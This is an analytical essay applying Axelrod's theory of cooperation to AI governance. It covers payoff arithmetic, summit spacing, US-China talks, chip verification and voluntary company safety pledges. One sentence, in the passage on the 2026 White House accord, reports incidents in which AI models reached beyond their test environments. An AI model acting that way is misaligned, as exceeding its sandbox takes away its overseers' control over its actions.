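# Axelrod's advice on enlarging the shadow of the future, applied to AI governance

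## Axelrod's five prescriptions and the arithmetic behind them

The shadow of the future is the weight a party gives to expected later dealings when making a choice today. Two firms that will trade again next month have a reason to deal fairly that two strangers lack, even if neither firm is especially honest. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a theory on this observation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) asked when self-interested parties will cooperate without an authority to compel them, and used the seventh chapter, "How to Promote Cooperation," to advise reformers who can change the conditions under which such parties meet. Axelrod recalled in a short 1992 note with the same title as the chapter that a concern with international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war, had first prompted this work.

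Axelrod's advice is relevant to AI governance, the rules, agreements and institutions that steer AI development, because AI developers and their governments also face one another with little authority above them. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow development. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the situation in Axelrod's terms, saying that slowing down together may be safer but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. Axelrod's own cases come from the US Senate, trench warfare, biology and the Cold War, so applying his advice to AI extends the book.

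### The game

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Axelrod's version, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points (the temptation, T), two cooperators get 3 each (the reward, R), two defectors get 1 each (the punishment, P), and a player who cooperates against a defector gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S).

Suppose two AI developers are each about to finish a new model. A developer cooperates by completing its safety tests and holding the release until the model passes, and defects by skipping the tests to ship sooner. The first number in each cell is the first developer's score.

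| | Second developer takes care | Second developer chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| First developer takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First developer chooses speed | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Speed earns a developer 5 points (T) rather than 3 (R) if the rival takes care, and 1 (P) rather than 0 (S) if the rival also chooses speed. Both developers can work out that speed is better either way, so each ends up with 1 point instead of the 3 they would each have earned by taking care. The definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma requires only that T > R > P > S and that R exceed the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The two sides' payoffs need not be equal or even in the same units, so the definition can still apply when one party is counting revenue and the other national security.

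Playing the game several times does not help if both players know how many rounds there will be. If two developers know they will each make exactly ten releases, both defect at the tenth because there are no later rounds to protect. Both foresee this at the ninth, so they gain nothing by restraint and defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first. But it depends on a known last round. If neither developer can tell which release will be the last, defecting in any round may lead to losses in later ones.

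### How much future is enough

The size of the loss depends on the discount parameter, w, which is the importance of the next move relative to the current one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is below 1 because players prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, and because the relationship may end before the next move. If w is 0.9, a point on every move is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 1/(1−w), or 10 points.

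In Axelrod's worked example, a player faces TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Always cooperating earns R/(1−w). Always defecting earns the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff on every later move, for a total of T + wP/(1−w). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns (T + wS)/(1−w²). No other patterns need checking, because TIT FOR TAT's choice depends only on the other player's previous move, so the best way to respond to it repeats a sequence of at most two moves.

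| w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The first and last rows are Axelrod's, and the middle rows use the same formulas. The book prints 6.2 for the final entry, but its formula gives 5.5. Cooperation easily scores highest at 0.9 but lowest at 0.3.

The threshold for w comes from two comparisons. Cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when R/(1−w) ≥ T + wP/(1−w), or w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), which is one half here. It does at least as well as alternating when R(1+w) ≥ T + wS, or w ≥ (T−R)/(R−S), which is two thirds here. In the second fraction, T−R is what one defection gains, and R−S is what the defector loses on the next move, when it cooperates again and the other player defects in return. Both conditions have to hold, so w must be at least 2/3, the larger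 of the two.

Axelrod uses a failing manufacturer to show how cooperation breaks down when the future matters too little to sustain it. Once customers expect the company to go under, even the best of them start refusing to pay, claiming defects or late delivery.

A high w makes cooperation possible but does not produce it by itself. Universal defection is stable at every value of w, since nobody gains by being the only cooperator. A small cluster of players using TIT FOR TAT can break this pattern. At w = 0.9, they do better than the habitual defectors around them if just 5 percent of their dealings are with one another.

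The threshold also applies only if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual caution, P exceeds R, the fraction (T−R)/(T−P) rises above 1, and no w is high enough. Game theorists call this game Deadlock, and the single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have that order. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* instead starts from a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma reading for the opposite reason, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and does not serve even the racer's own interest.

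TIT FOR TAT became prominent by winning two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran. The first had 14 entries and the second had 62, and players in the second did not know how long a game would last. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original program code and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. TIT FOR TAT came first in about 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate variant that had a way to escape cycles of retaliation came first in about 31 percent. They also found that the original field had been especially favourable to TIT FOR TAT, which fits Axelrod's proof that no strategy is best against all opponents when w is high.

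The harsher strategy of never cooperating again after one defection finished 52nd of the 62 entries in the second tournament, although with these payoffs it can hold a rival to cooperation at a w of only 1/2. Axelrod (2000) explained in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that opponents who tried a single defection could not know it would set off endless punishment, and that one misread move is enough to start it.

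### The prescriptions

Axelrod's first prescription is to enlarge the shadow of the future, most directly by making interactions last longer. In the static trenches of the First World War, the same small units faced each other for long periods, and soldiers often defied their commanders by not shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. A British officer recalled French troops who fired two shots for every one that came over but never fired first. Tony Ashworth, whose history of the system Axelrod draws on, estimated that such restraint occurred in about a third of British divisions' tours in the trenches. In mobile warfare, a unit met a different enemy at each engagement, so the soldiers it spared would not be there to return the favor.

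More frequent dealings also raise w. Axelrod stresses that w compares one move with the next, not one year with the next. Suppose players value a payoff two years away half as much as the same payoff today. If they deal every two years, w is 0.5 and cooperation fails the test. If they deal every year, w is about 0.71 and cooperation passes. If they deal every quarter, w is about 0.92. These figures assume that the relationship is otherwise certain to continue and that the payoffs keep their proportions. The same reasoning would favour regularly scheduled AI summits over occasional ones.

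Concentrating dealings among a few parties also makes those dealings more frequent and helps a cooperative cluster form. Axelrod's examples include birds with fixed territories and officials in specialised departments. He adds that firms in a comfortable industry keep newcomers out for the same reason, to protect their restraints on competition. The devices that sustain a safety agreement would therefore also sustain a cartel. The arithmetic also does not cover a group acting together, because Axelrod's players meet in pairs, however many partners each has. Axelrod acknowledges in his notes that in a larger group the harm from a defection spreads over everyone, the defector may stay anonymous, and no single player controls what the defector earns.

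Splitting a bargain into stages works on the same principle. Axelrod recommends dividing an arms control treaty into many small steps. Each side can then respond to an inadequate move at the next step, and cheating on any one step gains little compared with the cooperation still to come. Henry Kissinger arranged Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war this way, matching each stage to an Egyptian move towards normal relations.

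Lengthening the shadow of the future may make an agreement easier to keep but harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. He modelled this as a contest over which deal to adopt, followed by a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the states must keep it. The longer the parties expect a deal to last, the more its terms matter and the more reason each has to hold out for better ones. Fearon thought this explained the early Cold War arms competition better than Axelrod's kind of theory could.

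The second prescription is to change the payoffs, as governments do when they punish tax evasion. The change does not have to eliminate the dilemma. Suppose a regulator fines a developer one point for shipping an untested model while its rival waits, which lowers T from 5 to 4. Defection still scores higher in any single round, but both fractions fall to 1/3, so the required w drops from 2/3 to 1/3. At w = 0.5, where cooperation used to fail, it now scores 6 points, against 5 for always defecting and 5.3 for alternating.

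*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to changes in Axelrod's payoffs: high shared gains from cooperation (a higher R), high shared losses from mutual defection (a lower P), little advantage from exploiting a cooperator (a lower T) and little exposure to being exploited (a higher S). Raising S from 0 to 0.5 makes a first cooperative step less risky, but it also makes alternating between defection and cooperation more rewarding, so the required w rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

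Axelrod's third prescription is to teach people to care about each other, which changes how they value the payoffs. If each player counts a fifth of the other's score as its own, T, R, P and S become 5, 3.6, 1.2 and 1, and the required w falls to about 0.54. Axelrod warns that selfish people can live off generous ones. His remedy, which is close to reciprocity, is to be generous to everyone at first and afterwards only to those who return it. Askell and colleagues make the related point that treating companies as driven purely by profit can be self-fulfilling.

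Axelrod's fourth prescription is to teach reciprocity. He argues that unconditional cooperation rewards exploiters and leaves everyone else to deal with them, whereas a community of reciprocators polices itself by retaliating against any member who exploits another. But reciprocity can lead to feuds, because two TIT FOR TAT players can retaliate back and forth indefinitely over a single injury. Axelrod therefore suggests retaliating with only nine tenths of the injury received. For AI companies, reciprocity would mean making their own restraint depend on their rivals' conduct, as some safety pledges do.

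The fifth prescription is to improve recognition, the ability to identify the other player and know what it did, because players cannot reciprocate a move they cannot see. Axelrod's main example is verification in nuclear arms control. The difficulty of telling an underground explosion from an earthquake had long blocked a complete ban on testing, but by 1984 seismology had largely removed that obstacle. Skipping tests on an AI model produces no comparable signal, and an outsider may have no way to learn which tests a developer skipped.

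### When the shadow is effective

In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), published a year after the book, Axelrod and Robert Keohane, a theorist of international institutions, named four conditions that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about the others' actions, and quick feedback when those actions change. The first is close to w, and the third restates the need for recognition.

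Quick feedback matters because a defector keeps getting the temptation payoff until the other side notices. With Axelrod's payoffs, if retaliation comes on the next move, always defecting scores no better than cooperating once w reaches 0.5. If the victim needs three rounds to notice, w has to reach about 0.79.

Stakes are regular when no single round is worth much more than the others. At w = 0.9, a defector who faces retaliation in every later round loses 18 points of future reward. Defecting gains only 2 points in an ordinary round, but it gains 20 in a round with ten times the usual stakes, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

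Axelrod and Keohane illustrated the condition by contrasting bank lending with the crisis of 1914. Banks renegotiating foreign governments' debts knew they would deal with those governments and each other repeatedly, so a small bank was reluctant to double-cross a large one. In 1914 some German leaders believed that a decisive war could settle their country's security problems for good, and that striking before the enemy had mobilised would gain them far more than any ordinary move. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a party that expects to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate.

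AI development could resemble either case. Askell and colleagues observe that much discussion of AI races assumes a definitive endpoint. They call this assumption speculative and say developers may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. A developer that expects the next model to decide the contest is closer to the position of 1914, while one that expects to meet the same rivals at every later release is closer to that of the banks. The comparison with the banks holds at least while no developer is far ahead, but Askell and colleagues also note that perpetual races tend to collapse into monopolies held by the leader.

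## Summits, staged agreements and issue linkage between states

The closest thing states have to a repeated game over AI is a series of summits that began in Britain, at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they agreed to meet again. Every government present signed, but the declaration did not commit any of them to a duty specific enough to violate.

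In Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The ministers promised to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, with proposals due before the next summit, in France. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign. Sixteen AI companies made separate safety commitments.

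The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 did not produce the thresholds. France and India, the joint hosts, gathered delegates from more than 100 countries and shifted the agenda from safety towards investment and access. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security.

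The United States signed again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where more than 80 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration made up of voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss hosts want to emphasize participation by developing countries. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the summit, and the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on it, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported. The series has no permanent secretariat, so each host starts with its own staff and agenda.

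Some work continues between summits. Axelrod argued that organisations promote cooperation by having people deal with one another repeatedly, over a long period and at several levels. Specialists work together constantly and pass hard questions up to superiors who also meet often. A network of government AI safety institutes comes closest to this arrangement. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members run joint tests of models. They include the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

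The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and about 30 countries, including China, have nominated experts to its advisory panel. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Its contributors survey what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, which gives states a common picture of the danger. They do not inspect what any particular government or company has done, so their work does not help states detect cheating.

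### How far apart the meetings are

If the contest is permanent and a payoff two years away is worth half as much as one today, yearly meetings (w = 0.71) and quarterly ones (w = 0.92) both clear the 2/3 threshold. If the contest instead has a 25 percent chance of ending each year, because one side gains a decisive lead or relations collapse, w for yearly meetings falls to 0.71 × 0.75, or 0.53. (The 25 percent is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured it.) For quarterly meetings, w is the fourth root of that, 0.85, so only quarterly meetings still clear the threshold.

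For an interval of t years the formula is 0.5^(t/2) × 0.75^t. Applied to the actual gaps between summits, it gives these values:

| Gap | Months | w, contest permanent | w, 25% yearly chance of an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Seoul to Paris | 8.7 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12.2 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The gap between summits has grown each time. Even if the contest never ends, w drops below 2/3 when meetings are more than 14 months apart, and the wait for the Geneva summit is longer than that. With the assumed chance that the contest ends, the limit falls to just under eight months, and only the first gap was shorter than that.

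The technology has moved in the opposite direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. That rate means roughly a tenfold rise in a year and, if it held throughout, a rise of about 22 times between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. Time horizons do not measure what states stand to gain by cheating, but delegates who agreed on rules for the models of February 2026 would be discussing very different models when they next met.

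More frequent summits would help only if they counted as moves in Axelrod's sense, meaning that a government could see there that another had defected and could respond. The ministers at Seoul set themselves a deadline for risk thresholds and missed it, and nobody retaliated. The Americans and British refused to sign in Paris and faced no penalty. The obligations are so vague that a government could attend every summit for ten years without learning whether its partners were cooperating.

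### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese leaders have met much more often. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November, with another expected in Miami in December. The longest gap between these meetings is a little over four months, which puts w at about 0.80 even with the 25 percent risk.

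It is unclear whether this pace will last. The Shenzhen and Miami meetings are part of Asia-Pacific and G20 leaders' gatherings that China and the United States happened to host in the same year. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant it warmly, but it implies a short shadow of the future, since his final term ends in January 2029. An earlier AI dialogue that Joe Biden's administration opened with China in Geneva in May 2024 never reached a second round.

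The current AI dialogue between China and the United States began in September under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to continue it, with another exchange due in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue would also cover sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating, which is close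 to Axelrod's case for organisations.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also promised that humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's later remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control.

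It is hard to see how either government could catch the other breaking the military promise, because a missile looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program chose the target. The incident channel carries only what a government decides to report, so it suits accidents that both sides want to contain, but a government hiding a violation would not use it. As of mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

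### Splitting a bargain into steps

When states have something definite to exchange, Axelrod advises them to exchange it in pieces. Suppose an agreement is worth 12 points to each side, and a side that cheats gets 10 more. If both must carry out the whole agreement at once, each gains by cheating, because the victim has no later cooperation to withhold.

If the governments divide the agreement into five equal steps, each step is worth 2.4 points and cheating on it gains 2. A government that cheats at the first step gains 2 but loses the remaining four, worth 9.6. At the fourth step it still loses 2.4. At the fifth it loses nothing, so nothing deters cheating there unless the parties expect further dealings worth more than 2 points. Without such dealings, the expectation of cheating at the fifth step removes the reason to comply at the fourth, and so on back to the first, as in any game with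 a known last round.

The time between steps also affects whether states cooperate. If the steps come quarterly and w is 0.85, the future cooperation at stake is worth about 6.6 points at the first step and 2.05 at the fourth, so cooperation holds through the fourth step, though only barely. If they come yearly and w is 0.53, a state already gains by cheating at the third step, where the remaining cooperation is worth only 1.95 points.

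The example also assumes that the temptation can be divided as neatly as the work, which may not be true of AI. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, who study technology races, point out that a half-finished nuclear weapon has little value and that advanced AI may have a similar tipping point. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), they expect near-term AI research to pay off gradually but think the largest gains could come all at once. If the final step accounts for 6 of the 10 points of temptation, the first four steps become easier to protect, but the fifth needs later dealings worth more than 6 points.

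Stafford and Trager suggest a bargain that could proceed in stages. The leading country would share technical discoveries, and the trailing country would stop pursuing the most dangerous kind of AI. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Each disclosure would then reward a period of restraint, and either side could stop at the next date if the other had not kept its commitments.

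A ban with a condition for lifting it is a blunter design. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Neither condition concerns a rival state's conduct, so a government that signed such a ban would still need another way to tell, month by month, whether its rivals were complying.

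The value of verification depends on what the governments want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If both are sufficiently afraid of losing control of the technology, each pauses whatever the other does, and inspection adds little. If they are somewhat less afraid, each wants to pause only if the other does too, so reliable evidence of the other's conduct could decide the outcome. If they are less afraid still, at least one state prefers to race even if the other pauses. Verification alone does not change that preference, although the threat of future retaliation might.

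### Checking what the other side did

In *Part III* of their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a proposal for AI chips with an extra processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and what it will do. Rival blocs would each have to trust the device, so one option is to give every chip two such processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock down if their outputs disagree. A chip would also disable itself if it detected tampering. An international body would monitor the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies looked for hidden ones.

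Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sample one in a thousand and a cheat has slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, they have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. The chance rises above 99 percent for 5,000 chips and falls below 10 percent for 100. Sampling therefore works best against violations that need many chips, such as secretly training a powerful model. Smuggling a finished model out of the system might require only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Sampling would almost certainly miss that device, so their other layers of oversight would have to catch it.

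An agreement can deter cheating even if detection takes time. With Axelrod's payoffs and quarterly moves at w = 0.85, permanent cheating does no better than cooperation if the other side notices within four rounds, or about a year. That would be enough time for most treaties, but in AI a year's head start now amounts to a tenfold gain on METR's measure, and the calculation assumes that the stakes stay constant.

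Aarne and Petrie also propose that updates to the chips' rules expire after a set time, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. If the parties had to agree to renew each update, every renewal would be a move in Axelrod's sense, since a government that suspected cheating could withhold its consent.

### Linking chips, trade and safety

A government that cannot retaliate effectively over AI may be able to retaliate over something else. Axelrod and Keohane called this issue linkage, in which a state makes its conduct on one issue depend on what others do on another. Their main example is the Washington naval treaty of 1922. Japan, Britain and the United States agreed to limit battleships partly because they also bargained over Pacific fortifications, trade in China and Japan's territorial claims.

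Suppose that a state gains 4 points by breaking an AI safety agreement and loses future cooperation worth 3. That agreement fails on its own. If the state breaks a trade agreement with the same partners, it gains 1 point and loses 6, so the trade agreement holds. If the states link the two agreements so that a breach of either ends both, a state that breaks both gains 5 points and loses 9, so both agreements hold. But if a technical advance raises the gain from breaking the safety agreement from 4 points to 9, a state that breaks both gains 10 points and still loses 9. Both agreements then collapse, even though the trade agreement would have survived alone.

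Linking issues has both widened the dispute over American chip export controls and helped to settle it. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. That September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Within weeks a dispute about corporate ownership had grown to cover minerals and nearly all trade. American and Chinese leaders then suspended the main measures together.

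These bargains exchanged chips for minerals and calmer trade, with no safety conditions. Chips may also be losing their value as a reward. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China is building its own supply.

The current talks remain vulnerable to the same kind of quarrel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. The trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and because the AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt it. Bessent has tried to keep the promise on military decisions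 separate, insisting that competition over AI would not affect it. This separation protects the promise from trade disputes, but it also prevents either side from using trade to enforce it.

Stafford and Trager's proposal would offer states technology in exchange for restraint, on the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty gives states that forgo nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, which Stafford and Trager attribute partly to alliances. Critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons know-how.

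Their central argument is that sharing technology can work where paying a rival to stop does not. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the other side to race effectively. The other side foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the other side can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the other side close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal. In their model, this can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They add that a leader would often find it hard to hide discoveries while making money from them.

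Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, but they also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Sharing the benefits of AI could reduce that advantage. A sharing agreement would therefore have to keep the laggard from falling too far behind without bringing it level, and both governments would have to agree on how far apart they were.

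American policy currently takes the opposite approach. Bessent expects to exchange testing methods with China, but has also said American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

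## Company safety commitments as a test of reciprocity

AI companies deal with one another far more often than governments do. They release competing models every few months, hire each other's staff and study each other's safety reports. By Axelrod's reasoning, they should therefore find it easier to hold a rival to its commitments. Since 2023 the largest companies have signed several voluntary safety pledges. If they practise reciprocity, their reactions should show it when one of them breaks a pledge.

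### The pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, share information about risks, and publish what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by summer 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments. The companies accepted third-party oversight, but nobody settled who would hold them accountable, according to Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards*.

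Sixteen companies made more specific promises at Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. These promises are specific enough that a company can clearly break them. But each company set its own limits and judged its own models against them, and the only penalty for a breach was damage to its reputation.

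On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, described in most detail in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026). The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees all three. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the hacking clause followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. The accord created no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

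Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In Axelrod's self-policing community, members punish one another's defections, but under the accord each company polices only itself. Each picks its own auditor, who reports to the company's own board, and the published terms do not require the company to show rivals the results. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, so they deal with one another repeatedly but have little information about who has complied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

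The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to build ways of shutting models down even during training, and to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories went further than the White House accord by accepting oversight by national authorities, but they named no penalty. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that they also set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

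Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments as signatories. Only two of the six companies that had signed in Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic, are on the list. Within a month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had made another pledge, accepting ten principles drafted after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December).

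### What happened to the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It broke the eight commitments into specific indicators and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

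A company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, so a score of zero does not prove that it broke its commitment. But for reciprocity, the silence matters almost as much as a breach would, because it gave rivals nothing to respond to.

Not every company that made the Seoul promises published a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent. Most companies gave no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies follow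 them, but a company can hardly break a promise to pause if it never says when it would do so.

Some lapses were visible. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and the company denied the accusation. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May deadline for a final framework, and in July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, but they spoke as individuals. There is no public record of another signatory withholding anything from either Google or xAI in response.

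AI companies can retaliate against each other. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI had broken the terms of service. Anthropic could enforce that commercial contract by itself, but no company had a comparable right under the Seoul commitments, and none had agreed what it would withhold from a signatory that broke them.

Axelrod would have considered the silence risky. He began his tournaments believing that one should be slow to anger, but concluded that it is better to respond quickly, because a defector who meets no response learns that defection works. The response can be smaller than the offence. For example, companies that share information about safety incidents through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could withhold some of it from a member that hid its own incidents. That would hurt the offender a little and could be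 reversed as soon as it complied, though it would also leave everyone slightly less informed about dangers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have written a more drastic response into their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a more protective level" than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 similarly said that if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without adequate protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would also acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate.

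One can defend these clauses as reciprocity. If a careful developer speeds up when a rival does, the rival's payoff falls from 5 points a round to 1. A rival that expects this has less reason to start cutting corners, and the careful developer does not lose the market to that rival.

The companies give a different justification. Anthropic argued that once someone else had created a serious danger, its own contribution would add little. That argument would justify relaxing safeguards even if doing so deterred nobody. Each later developer could also make it, and it would be stronger each time because the existing danger would be greater.

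A TIT FOR TAT player retaliates only against the player that defected, but a company that retaliates by relaxing its safeguards puts everyone at greater risk, including rivals that stayed careful. Those rivals may then invoke their own clauses and relax their safeguards too. One developer releasing a dangerous system without safeguards is enough to start this chain. If each of ten developers independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent a year.

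Misjudgement could also start such a slide. Suppose two developers begin with equal safeguards and match each other at every review, but each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 percent because it sees only part of what the other does. Their safeguards fall below half the original level after seven reviews. If each goes only halfway towards the level it thinks it sees, the same fall takes 14 reviews. A milder response, which Axelrod recommended for damping feuds, lets the effect of a single mistake die away, but a constant bias adds a new mistake at every review. A fixed minimum would stop the slide. Better information might also stop it, which is why OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is valuable. Neither clause stated when safeguards would go back up if the rival improved, although TIT FOR TAT returns to cooperation once the other player does.

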